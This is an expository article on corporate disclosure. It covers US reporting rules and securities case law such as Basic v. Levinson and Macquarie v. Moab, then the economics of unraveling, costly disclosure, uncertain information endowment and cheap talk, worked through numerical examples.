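# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and strategic silence in corporate reporting

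## What can outsiders know about a company, and what may it keep to itself?

Corporate disclosure is the release of information about a company to people outside it. Managers know about a company's orders, debts, lawsuits and product faults before anyone else does, and economists call this gap "information asymmetry". Most countries close part of the gap by requiring companies with publicly traded shares to publish accounts on a fixed schedule. Managers decide whether to disclose much of the rest, including forecasts, product claims and a good deal of the bad news that arrives between reporting dates.

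Outsiders use what they learn about a company to make decisions. Investors decide whether to buy or sell its shares, and at what price. Lenders decide whether to lend, how much interest to charge and when to demand early repayment. Customers want to know whether a product works and is safe and, if they are signing a long contract, whether the company will survive to honor it. Regulators decide whether to approve a drug, order a recall or open an investigation. A bank can require monthly accounts as a condition of a loan, and a regulator can often order a company to hand over documents. Small shareholders and ordinary customers can do neither, so they depend on what the company publishes.

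### Claims that outsiders can check

How much outsiders can learn from a company's statement depends heavily on whether they can check it. If a mining company announces that it has $200 million in a named bank, an auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. A statement that outsiders can check in this way is a verifiable disclosure, and the company can make it truthfully or stay silent but cannot lie undetected. No record could confirm or refute a chief executive's claim that the company has the best managers in the industry. Economists call such a claim cheap talk, because a badly run company could make it just as easily.

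Many useful claims cost money to check. The same company might announce that its land holds two million ounces of gold. To confirm this, somebody has to drill and pay a laboratory to test the samples, and the published results may show rivals where to buy land. A disclosure cost is any expense or harm a firm incurs by revealing information, such as an audit fee, a lost advantage over rivals or exposure to lawsuits.

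A claim that cannot be checked today may become checkable later. Earnings guidance, a company's voluntary forecast of its own earnings, cannot be checked on the day management publishes it. A few months later, anyone can compare it with the actual results, although outsiders still cannot see whether the managers believed the forecast when they made it. It is also much easier to check that a statement is accurate than that it is complete. The bank can confirm the $200 million, but not that the company has no unreported loan somewhere else.

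Economists care about the distinction between verifiable claims and cheap talk, which can't be verified, because of an argument called unraveling. When firms can prove their claims, the better-than-average ones disclose. This lowers the average among the firms still silent, so the better of those disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. Cheap talk creates no such pressure because the worst firms can make the same claims as the best.

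### The US reporting calendar

Much of US securities law works by having somebody check claims that outsiders could not check themselves, on a timetable the company does not choose. The regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Office of Investor Education and Advocacy describes the two regular reports in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*.

Form 10-K, the annual report, covers the company's business, its main risks, significant lawsuits, executive pay and the financial statements. In a section called management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A, managers explain the results in their own words and must describe known trends or uncertainties that could materially affect them. An independent accountant audits the financial statements by gathering evidence for the figures and giving an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position. At large companies the accountant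 also reports on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts reliable. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the whole report. The SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, though it must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years.

After each of the first three quarters, the company files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, which the SEC (2026) has proposed to make optional. Larger companies must file within 40 days of the quarter's end and the rest within 45, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. An accounting firm must review the quarterly statements but need not audit them, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). In a review, the accountants mostly question managers and look for figures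 that seem out of line. They do not normally write to the bank to confirm the company's balances.

Form 8-K covers events that fall between the regular reports. The SEC's investor office lists the triggers in *How to Read an 8-K*, including a bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive, a change of auditor and a large write-down. For most of them, the company has four business days to file. A company must report a loan default if the consequences are serious enough, since the lender can typically demand the whole balance at once and other lenders may then have the right to do the same. But some important news doesn't trigger a filing. A manufacturer generally has to file if its biggest customer cancels a supply contract early. If the contract instead runs to its end date and the customer goes elsewhere, the manufacturer also loses the sales, but the expiry alone doesn't trigger an 8-K.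 A company can choose to report anything else it considers important under the form's "Other Events" item.

Investors usually learn a quarter's results before the full statements appear. Many companies issue a press release, called an earnings release, and hold a conference call with analysts shortly afterwards. The release is voluntary, as the SEC noted in its *Request for Comment on Earnings Releases and Quarterly Reports* (2018). However, Deloitte's *Press Releases* explains that once a company has announced results, it must give the SEC a Form 8-K within four business days. In legal terms, the company "furnishes" this form rather than "files" it, which carries lighter liability, but SEC staff still treat a failure to furnish it as a violation.

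No auditor has to check the earnings release or the call, so the figures that investors see first, and often trade on, are among those that outsiders have checked least. Companies also make the most use of non-GAAP measures in their releases. These are performance figures that a company defines itself, outside the standard accounting rules, known as Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). A typical one is "adjusted earnings" that leave out the cost of layoffs. The company must show how such a figure differs from the nearest standard one, but otherwise it has wide latitude. All but 31 of the companies in the S&P 500 index presented at least one non-GAAP measure in their release for the first quarter of 2020, according to *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* (2020), from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body. When such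 measures appear in the annual report, the auditor mainly has to read them alongside the audited accounts, as CAQ explains in *The Role of Auditors in Company-Prepared Information*.

Under European Union law, a listed company must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, and may delay only under set conditions. A US company may generally wait for its next report unless a specific rule requires earlier disclosure.

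### Materiality

Many of these duties apply only to material facts. Under the US test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The test is easy enough to apply to past events, but harder to apply to events that may never happen, such as the merger under negotiation in the leading case.

Basic Incorporated, a maker of materials for the steel industry, held talks about a takeover by Combustion Engineering. Between October 1977 and November 1978, Basic made three public statements denying that merger negotiations were under way. In December 1978, it announced that its board had accepted Combustion's offer. Shareholders who had sold at lower prices in the meantime sued. The trial court ruled for the company, holding that any misstatement about the talks was immaterial because they had not been "destined, with reasonable certainty"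 to end in an agreement.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that courts must decide whether merger talks are material by weighing the probability that the deal will go through together with its magnitude for the company. For example, most investors in a $1 billion company would want to know about a 10% chance of a merger that would add $500 million, which is worth $50 million in expectation, but few would care about a near-certain gain of $100,000 from selling a warehouse. The Court did not ask judges to calculate expected values, and it left materiality to the facts of each case. It also held that a company's wish for secrecy has no bearing on whether a fact is material.

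A test this open-ended gives managers a lot of discretion. They apply it first and in private, and outsiders can dispute the result only if they eventually learn of the fact.

### The law on silence

A company can be free to withhold a fact even when it is material. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, prohibits false statements of material fact. Paragraph (b) also prohibits omitting a material fact that is necessary to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. The rule does not create a general duty to disclose. According to a footnote in *Basic*, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." A reply of "no comment" generally counts as silence too. Basic, the company in that case, got into legal trouble because it denied being in merger talks. The appeals court had reasoned that the company had no general duty to disclose the talks, but that whatever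 it said about them could not be so incomplete as to mislead.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether shareholders can sue for fraud when a company's report leaves out something that a rule requires it to disclose. A subsidiary of Macquarie stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which has a sulfur content of around 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on the sulfur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had to discuss the cap under Item 303, the SEC rule requiring companies to describe known trends in the MD&A, and that the omission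 was therefore fraud.

The justices ruled unanimously that Item 303 alone could not support the claim. They distinguished a pure omission, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning, from a half-truth, which is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, whereas telling the parents nothing would be a pure omission. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, because a court must identify a statement before it can decide whether an omission made that statement misleading.

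Moab's best argument was that reasonable investors know the MD&A has to describe known trends, so when it mentions none they conclude that there are none. This is a plausible account of how investors read. It also means that silence can reassure them when disclosure is compulsory, whereas in the unraveling argument silence makes them suspicious because disclosure is voluntary. The Court rejected Moab's argument on legal grounds. Accepting it would have deleted the words "statements made" from the rule. It would also have left no purpose for a clause in section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, under which investors can already sue when required facts are missing from a registration statement, the document a company files to sell new securities to the public.

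The decision protects silence less than it may seem to. The SEC can still punish a company for violating Item 303, and shareholders can still sue over half-truths. The Court's example of a pure omission was a company that files no MD&A at all, which few listed companies would risk. Once a company has filed one, a shareholder's lawyer can search it for a sentence that the omission made misleading. The justices declined to say what counts as a "statement made", when a statement becomes a half-truth, or whether the other two paragraphs of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. Insiders who hold material information must also generally disclose it or refrain from trading the company's shares. Outside such settled cases, it is less clear when a duty to disclose arises; Langevoort (2025) cites an earlier article he wrote with Mitu Gulati on the confusion in the case law.

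### Ways of keeping outsiders in the dark

A company can withhold a fact, delay it or obscure it, and the law treats these methods differently. Take a listed company that makes electric heaters and has begun to receive reports of fires. It can publish nothing, which is lawful towards investors where no rule requires disclosure. It can announce the fires a few months late, while people go on buying heaters and shares on old information. Or it can publish on time but obscure the news, with a dense paragraph about "thermal events" deep in the annual report and an adjusted profit figure that leaves out the refunds. None of these methods requires a false sentence, though an obscure account may well be a half-truth.

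Private briefings give some outsiders information before others. If the company tells a few favored analysts about the fires, their clients sell, and the other shareholders learn of the problem from the fall in the share price.

Managers who suspect a fault may cancel the laboratory test that would confirm it, so there is never a result to withhold. They can then truthfully report that they have no evidence of a fault. Disclosure rules do little to prevent this because most of them apply only to what a company knows.

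Withholding information from a regulator differs from staying silent towards the market, because safety regulators commonly have a legal right to the information and rely on the manufacturer's own test data. A company that leaves fires out of a required safety report breaks a specific duty, regardless of what it owes its shareholders.

Forgery is the most radical method. If the company alters the laboratory report, an outsider who checks the safety claim will find a document that confirms it. The definition of a verifiable statement assumes that a lie would be discovered, and forged evidence makes that assumption false.

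## Why would a company reveal bad news that nobody forces it to reveal?

Investors still have to price the shares of a company that publishes nothing. Between 1978 and 1981, a few economists worked out the unraveling argument in full. They concluded that, under the right conditions, even a company with fairly bad news will publish it, because investors would otherwise assume the news was worse.

The argument grew out of George Akerlof's 1970 article on "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them, so the average falls and the price falls with it. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) used examples from the labor market to consider what happens when people can certify their quality instead of leaving the market. He wrote that certification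 "unravels from the top down". Workers who are more productive than average gain by proving it, and once the best have done so, the average among the uncertified falls and the next best have a reason to follow.

### An example with five firms

Suppose five firms are worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. Investors know these five values but not which firm has which. Each firm knows its own value and can prove it at no cost. The non-disclosure price, which is what investors will pay for a firm that discloses nothing, is the average value of the firms they believe to be silent.

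| Silent firms ($ million) | Non-disclosure price ($ million) | Firms that gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

The rows in the table are steps in a calculation that every firm can do in advance, so all but the worst firm disclose at once. The worst firm gets $10 million whether it discloses or not.

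The $20 million firm would be better off if all five firms stayed quiet, because it would then be priced at $30 million. But it can't stop the stronger firms from disclosing, and once they have, it must either prove that it is worth $20 million or be priced with the $10 million firm. As a group, the firms gain nothing from disclosure. Their average price is $30 million in every row of the table, so disclosure only moves money from the owners of weak firms to the owners of strong ones.

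### Why no mixed group can stay silent

In general, if a group of firms with different values stays silent, investors cannot tell them apart and pay the group's average value for each. Because the values differ, that average is less than the most valuable firm is worth. That firm could get its full value by disclosing, so it will. Therefore, no silent group with mixed values can last.

So only firms of a single value can stay silent, and that value must be the lowest. If only the $30 million firm stayed silent, investors would value any silent firm at $30 million, and the firms worth $10 million and $20 million would stop disclosing to get that higher valuation.

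The same reasoning works when values vary continuously. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of teaching slides from Duke University, takes firms whose values lie between 0 and 1. Firms above a threshold t disclose and those below it stay silent, so the non-disclosure price is the average value below the threshold, E[v | v ≤ t]. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t = E[v | v ≤ t]. If values are evenly spread, that average is t/2, so t must be zero. Other continuous distributions give the same answer, because the average of the values up to t is below t unless t is the lowest possible value.

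### Vague statements and skeptical buyers

Besides offering full proof or staying silent, a firm can say something true but vague. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that being vague does not help. He presented his result as generalizing one in Grossman and Hart (1980), *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, which analyzed takeover bids where the law requires the bidder to state why it is buying the shares.

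Grossman's example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If he says there are "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and earned more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with his statement, so he may as well give the exact number. They don't need past experience of him to reason this way.

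Grossman was mainly interested in monopolists. He thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would distinguish themselves from bad ones, but found it remarkable that a monopolist would also disclose everything. A listed company is in much the same position as a monopolist, since usually nobody else can publish its internal figures.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who earns a commission and holds several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer decides how many units to buy after hearing his report. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant, and noted that his proof is essentially Grossman's argument with a slightly different definition of equilibrium. The salesman can always reveal all his data, so he will conceal some only if the buyer's estimate of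 quality is at least as high as it would be with the full data. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot overestimate quality on average. Since the buyer's estimate is never too low and is right on average, it can never be too high.

To compare pieces of evidence, Milgrom needed a definition of good news that did not depend on a buyer's prior beliefs. He called one observation more favorable than another if it would leave every buyer who was initially uncertain about quality more optimistic than the other would. More optimistic means that the buyer thinks quality is at least as likely to exceed any given level, and more likely to exceed some level. He proved that this definition is equivalent to a condition on likelihoods. For any two quality levels, the ratio of an observation's probability at the higher level to its probability at the lower level must be greater for the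 more favorable observation.

For example, suppose good pumps pass a stress test 90% of the time and bad pumps pass 30% of the time. A pass is three times as likely from a good pump, and a failure is seven times as likely from a bad one. A buyer who initially thinks a pump has a 50% chance of being good raises that estimate to 75% after a pass and lowers it to 12.5% after a failure. A buyer who starts at 10% moves to 25% after a pass and to less than 2% after a failure. Although the two buyers still disagree about how likely the pump is to be good, both treat a failure as bad news, so they agree that a seller would want to hide it.

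Milgrom used the definition to study a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable ones and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The salesman discloses selectively, but the buyer isn't fooled. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a share offering in which officers show investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A skeptical investor would assume that whatever the officers left out was less impressive.

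The equilibrium depends on investors being skeptical of silence, even though they may never need to act on that skepticism. If every firm in the five-firm example discloses, investors never meet a silent one, but each firm's decision still depends on what investors would infer from silence. If investors would pay $30 million for a silent firm, the firms worth $10 million and $20 million would stay silent, and investors would find that they had overpaid. Only the belief that a silent firm is worth $10 million is consistent with how firms respond to it.

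In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Neither can do better by changing only his own behavior. Milgrom ruled this out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, including one he did not expect. A buyer who sees proof that a product is excellent will therefore take it into account.

### What the result assumes

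The unraveling theorem holds only if several conditions are all met. Outsiders must know that the firm has the information, disclosure must cost the firm nothing, and outsiders must be able to check what it discloses. Everyone must also agree on which news is good, the audience must draw the right inference from silence, and the firm must want a higher share price now.

If investors think a firm may not know its own value, its silence need not mean that it is hiding bad news. Firms that don't know their value are worth $30 million on average, so their presence among the silent firms raises the price of a silent firm above $10 million. Firms with bad news can then get this higher price by staying silent too. Milgrom recognized this difficulty. In his model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which outsiders find hard to verify about a real company.

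A firm may also stay silent because disclosure is costly. Suppose proving its value costs a firm $6 million, perhaps because the figures help its rivals. The firm worth $20 million would then net only $14 million by disclosing. If it stays silent along with the firm worth $10 million, investors value each at the average of the two, $15 million. Firms worth $30 million or more still disclose.

If nobody can verify the claims, unraveling never starts. The outcome is less clear when verification is imperfect. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certificates prevent full separation of good sellers from bad, but *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* shows that full separation is possible once the model includes buyers' decision whether to buy.

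Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for disclosure where quality is too costly to verify but a breakdown is easy to observe. For example, a machine might be worth $1,000 to its buyer if it works and $200 if it breaks. A full warranty pays $800 after a breakdown, so the buyer ends up with $1,000 of value either way and need not know the risk. At a price of $1,000, a seller whose machines break 5% of the time keeps $960 on average, and one whose machines break 40% of the time keeps $680. If a seller instead offers a machine for $800 with no warranty, the buyer can infer that it is unreliable, because the seller of reliable machines would make $160 less that way. The buyer refuses, since an unreliable machine is worth only $680 on average. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common. He noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the seller of burglar alarms.

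Audiences don't always agree on what counts as good news. Shareholders like high profits, but a union may respond to them by asking for higher wages, so a company facing both might not disclose its profits, whether high or low. In other settings, proving something doesn't benefit the speaker. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves that it is worth $100 to her, the monopolist charges $100 and she gains nothing from the purchase. The paper shows that games of this type have equilibria ranging from full disclosure to complete silence.

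Ali and colleagues also discuss health insurance, where the worry is that people will disclose information when they shouldn't. If healthy people volunteer their genetic test results, anyone who keeps a test private looks like a bad risk, so people who are allowed to disclose are in effect forced to. They note that the US Congress had this concern in mind when it prohibited health insurers in 2008 from basing contracts on genetic test results.

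The remaining two assumptions are that investors are skeptical of silence and that managers want a high share price today. If investors naively pay $30 million for any silent firm, the firms worth $10 million and $20 million will stay silent and get that price. A manager who is about to receive stock options priced at today's market value would like that value to be low, and may withhold good news until the grant date. A manager who won't sell shares until the annual accounts have revealed everything has little reason to disclose anything now.

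A less obvious requirement is that the audience's response can vary by small amounts, as a share price does. Suppose the five firms are applying for a bank loan on fixed terms, and the bank lends to any firm whose expected value is at least $30 million. If all five stay silent, the bank expects each to be worth $30 million and lends to them all, so even the best firm gains nothing by speaking. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyzes situations like this, in which the audience has only a limited number of responses. The same setting can support full disclosure, extensive withholding, or outcomes in between. Many decisions about companies are like this, including whether to approve a drug or order a recall.

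### Rivals who know the same facts

Skepticism requires the audience to know what the company might be hiding and what its interests are. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, published in the *Rand Journal of Economics* in 1986, asked whether competition between informed parties could replace this skepticism. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, since one interested party will reveal everything. Competition is not generally sufficient when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, but it can reduce or even remove the need for skepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

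The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions for the courtroom version. Both sides must know the same facts and be able to prove them, and one side must prefer the decision that a naive judge would reach with full information. That side then has the motive and the means to correct any omission that matters. A customer choosing between two electric heaters would not need to wonder why one manufacturer never mentions fires, because the other manufacturer would disclose the fire reports.

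In practice, the other manufacturer probably doesn't have the test results. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out that most work on several informed parties, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes they all have the same information. That assumption fits litigants who have obtained each other's documents much better than it fits companies that guard their own test results. Manufacturers' interests also may not be opposed. If they all buy the same faulty thermostat, none of them gains by disclosing the fault.

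*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that when evidence is free and verifiable, competing senders leave the audience at least as well off as a single sender would. This result does not hold for every form of persuasion, and *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites models in which competition reduces disclosure.

### Is a ban on lying enough?

If investors already infer bad news from a company's silence, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing. Grossman distinguished laws against lying from "positive disclosure" laws, which require sellers to reveal particular facts, and concluded that when disclosure or warranties are costless, the government has no reason to encourage either. The law only has to prohibit lying. Rule 10b-5(b), which does not cover pure omissions, comes close to this design.

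Grossman also thought broad mandates could do harm. US securities law requires a company issuing new stock to disclose all material facts. When something later goes wrong, investors can sue over a fact the company left out and search its records for evidence. Companies anticipate this and disclose an enormous amount, much of it possibly irrelevant. Buyers then have to pay to interpret it, and the documents may become too noisy for them to tell good companies from bad.

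He conceded that a mandate has one important advantage. The theorem works for specific questions that a buyer knows to ask. A house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know where to begin, and proving that every part is sound would be expensive for the seller. Requiring the seller to reveal known defects is cheaper. The same applies to a large company. An investor who had never thought about the sulfur in ships' fuel would have read nothing into Macquarie's silence about it.

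The case against mandates therefore depends on all the theorem's assumptions, and the one Grossman doubted most openly is that disclosure costs nothing. He acknowledged that the result fails when disclosure is costly and that costly disclosure involves important externalities, meaning effects on people outside the transaction. For instance, a company's figures may help investors value its competitors, but the company earns nothing from this and will not consider it when deciding whether to publish. Grossman told readers to view his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

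## When can a company hide bad news by saying nothing?

Unraveling stops when silence has an innocent explanation. A silent firm may be avoiding the expense of disclosure, or it may have nothing to report. Investors then can't be sure that it is hiding something, so firms with bad news can stay silent and benefit from that doubt.

How much companies can hide depends on the numbers. In the examples below, firm values are spread evenly from zero to $100 million, averaging $50 million. Investors know the range but not each firm's value.

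### Costly disclosure

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 article by Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost to the unraveling argument. With this cost, a firm discloses only if its value minus the cost is at least the price the market would give it if it stayed silent.

Suppose disclosure costs $10 million. Let T be the value above which firms disclose and P the price investors pay for a silent firm, both in millions of dollars. A firm worth exactly T does equally well either way, so T − 10 = P. Silent firms are worth between zero and T, with an average of T/2, so P = T/2. Solving the two equations gives T = 20 and P = 10. Every firm worth less than $20 million stays silent, and investors pay $10 million for each.

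A firm worth $25 million nets $15 million by disclosing, which is more than the $10 million investors would pay if it stayed silent. A firm worth $15 million would net only $5 million by disclosing, so it stays silent and accepts a price below its value. Only firms worth less than $10 million gain, because investors overpay for them.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the general condition T − c = E[x | x ≤ T], where x is the firm's value, c is the cost of disclosure and T is the value below which firms stay silent. With evenly spread values, T is twice the cost. A cost of $30 million silences every firm below $60 million, including some that are better than average, and at a cost of $50 million or more, no firm discloses. In Verrecchia's original version, investors also dislike risk. Zhu's lecture slides on Verrecchia (1983) show them subtracting an amount for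 remaining uncertainty, which is larger after silence than after disclosure, so silence becomes more expensive for the firm.

Disclosure only moves money between firms, so its cost leaves them worse off as a group. If disclosure costs $10 million, 80% of firms disclose, and the average firm ends up with $42 million instead of $50 million. Smith points out that a firm would therefore like to commit in advance never to disclose. Jovanovic concluded that the free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that the government should subsidize sales made without disclosure. He warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. Money that a firm spends on an audit is gone, but if disclosure instead hurts the firm by giving a rival useful information, the rival's gain offsets some of the loss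 to society.

A common criticism is that the cost of disclosure should depend on the news. Smith answers by asking what the news means for competitors. If a manufacturer has found a cheaper way to make its product, publishing this may persuade rivals to produce less, so it has good reason to disclose it. If its profits are high because demand for the product is booming, publishing them encourages others to enter the market. In a model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton (1990), the firm discloses everything when a rival would probably enter anyway. It may keep quiet when entry is expensive or the market looks poor, since silence might then keep the rival out. Alfred Wagenhofer (1990) found equilibria in which a firm discloses only middling news. The silent firms then include some with the best news as well as those with the worst, so investors cannot assume that silence means bad news.

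When proof is expensive, the case for relying on several informed parties is also weaker, because each party discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. According to Kartik and co-authors' *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, adding another informed party can even leave the audience worse off.

### Firms that may know nothing

Concern about rivals can't explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye's answer was uncertain information endowment, which means that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose. If some managers have nothing to report and cannot prove it, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Jung and Kwon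 (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

Suppose a firm is uninformed with probability p. Two groups are silent. The uninformed firms are a share p of the total and are worth $50 million on average. The informed firms below the threshold T are a share (1 − p)T/100 of the total and are worth T/2 on average. The non-disclosure price is the average over both groups:

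P = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

Disclosure is free here, so a firm at the threshold is indifferent when T = P. Writing t for T/100 and multiplying out, the equation rearranges to t² = p(1 − t)². Taking square roots gives t = √p(1 − t), and therefore

T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

| Chance that a firm is uninformed | Disclosure threshold ($ million) | Uninformed firms per 1,000 | Informed but silent firms per 1,000 |
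|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 250 | 250 |
| 4% | 17 | 40 | 160 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 90 |

A company can hide bad news even when investors have very little doubt that it is informed. When only one firm in a hundred is uninformed, 9% of the informed firms still stay silent, and investors know that nine out of ten silent firms are hiding something. But the tenth is uninformed and worth $50 million on average, which raises the price of a silent firm to about $9 million. Reducing doubt also has surprisingly little effect because the formula contains a square root. Cutting p from 4% to 1% only about halves the threshold.

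Smith notes that, besides uninformed managers, p can stand for managers who don't care about today's share price, or who know the facts but can't prove them.

In the uncertain-endowment model, investors always value a silent firm below the average, so a firm that knows it is better than average discloses. In the cost model, a large disclosure cost can keep above-average firms silent too. The models also differ on how volatility affects silence. If values ranged from zero to $200 million instead of $100 million, a $10 million cost would still silence only firms worth less than $20 million, so the share of silent firms would fall from 20% to 10%. In the endowment model, every dollar figure would double and the silent share would stay the same.

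Which model fits depends on whether outsiders know that the information exists. When a company blacks out a price in a contract it has to file with the SEC, everyone knows that it has the price, so a disclosure cost explains the silence better than ignorance does. Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders can't predict and whose patents can limit the harm from rivals. The model fits earnings guidance less well, because it is hard to believe that managers have no worthwhile information about their own company's earnings. Still, the 1% row in the table suggests that investors would need to be very sure that managers had such information before silence stopped hiding bad news.

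Bad news from another source can lead a silent firm to disclose. When p is 25%, a firm worth $25 million stays silent because investors will pay $33 million for it. If a newspaper then establishes that the firm is worth less than $40 million, the same calculation on the smaller range gives a non-disclosure price of a third of $40 million, or about $13 million. The firm therefore proves that it is worth $25 million. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can detect earlier withholding when managers respond to bad news by revealing that things are less bad than feared. However, a real manager could claim to have only just learned the firm's value.

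The argument also applies to news about risk. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* models managers who can learn and prove how variable their firm's cash flows are. Because investors dislike risk, informed managers disclose low variability and withhold high variability. They withhold more when investors think managers are more likely to be uninformed. If managers must pay to learn the figure, they may also be silent because they chose not to learn it.

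### One cost that only the firm knows

For forty years economists treated these as two separate explanations. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that both are cases of a single model, in which each firm has its own disclosure cost c and investors don't know what it is. A firm stays silent if its value minus its cost is less than the non-disclosure price, so one equation determines everything:

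P = E[x | x < P + c]

Setting the disclosure cost c to $10 million for every firm gives the cost model. Setting c to zero for most firms and infinite for a share p gives the endowment model, because a firm with no information stays silent, just as a firm with an infinite disclosure cost would. Akerlof's market for lemons also fits if c is what the owner of a good car loses by not selling it.

The cases in between are more realistic. Suppose half of firms can disclose for free and half face a cost of $20 million, so the average is still $10 million. The equation then gives a non-disclosure price of about $14 million. Firms with no cost disclose if they are worth more than $14 million, and the others only if they are worth more than $34 million. A firm worth $20 million may therefore publish its bad news while a firm worth $30 million says nothing. Companies often behave this way, though a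 single fixed threshold would rule it out. The uncertainty also raises the share of firms that stay silent in this example to about 24%, compared with 20% when every firm faces a cost of exactly $10 million. Bertomeu and colleagues also fit the model to data on earnings forecasts.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that a disclosure cost does not always lead some firms to stay silent, contrary to a widespread belief. The outcome depends on how much the best silent firm would gain by disclosing, which is its own value minus the average value of the silent firms. With evenly spread values, this gain shrinks as the threshold falls, from $25 million at a threshold of $50 million to $5 million at a threshold of $10 million. It eventually drops below any given cost, and unraveling stops there.

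The gap between the best silent firm and the average silent firm need not shrink if very bad outcomes are common. The paper's example is a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and long tails on both sides. In the lower tail, the number of firms falls by the same proportion with each equal step down, so the tail below any point has the same shape as the whole tail. The gap therefore stays the same however low the threshold goes. If the gap is $20 million and disclosure costs $10 million, the best silent firm always gains by disclosing, so eventually every firm does. If disclosure costs more than $20 million, some firms stay silent. No listed company has an endless lower tail, because share prices can't fall below zero, but the example explains why a company might pay to disclose a large loss if investors would otherwise imagine a ruinous one.

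Full disclosure can also occur when the cost of disclosing shrinks with the firm's value. If disclosure always costs 10% of that value, the equation's only solution for evenly spread values is a price of zero. The weakest firms would have the most to hide, but they can disclose for almost nothing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which people can pay to prove how recent their information is. The difference in value between slightly older and slightly newer information fades as both get old, so if there is no limit to how old information can be, any positive cost prevents full disclosure.

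The equation can have several solutions. In one example from *Random Disclosure Costs*, firms come from a weaker and a stronger group, and disclosure costs 3. The non-disclosure price can then be about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, depending only on which firms investors expect to stay silent. If they expect silence mostly from the weaker group, they pay little for silent firms, and the stronger firms disclose. If they expect silence from both groups, they pay more, and many stronger firms do stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the solution with the highest price, which also has the least disclosure, because every firm that would gain from that price has a reason to propose it.

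### Claims that nobody can check

So far, we have assumed that a firm must prove whatever it says. If it can't, its statements are cheap talk, and how much they convey depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. A manager who only wants the highest possible share price can't communicate anything this way.

Talk can carry some information when the manager wants only a modest exaggeration. A manager might want investors to overestimate the firm by $10 million and no more, because a larger error would end in embarrassing results. Investors still can't take an exact figure at face value. If they did, the manager of a firm worth $40 million would announce $50 million. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in such situations the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

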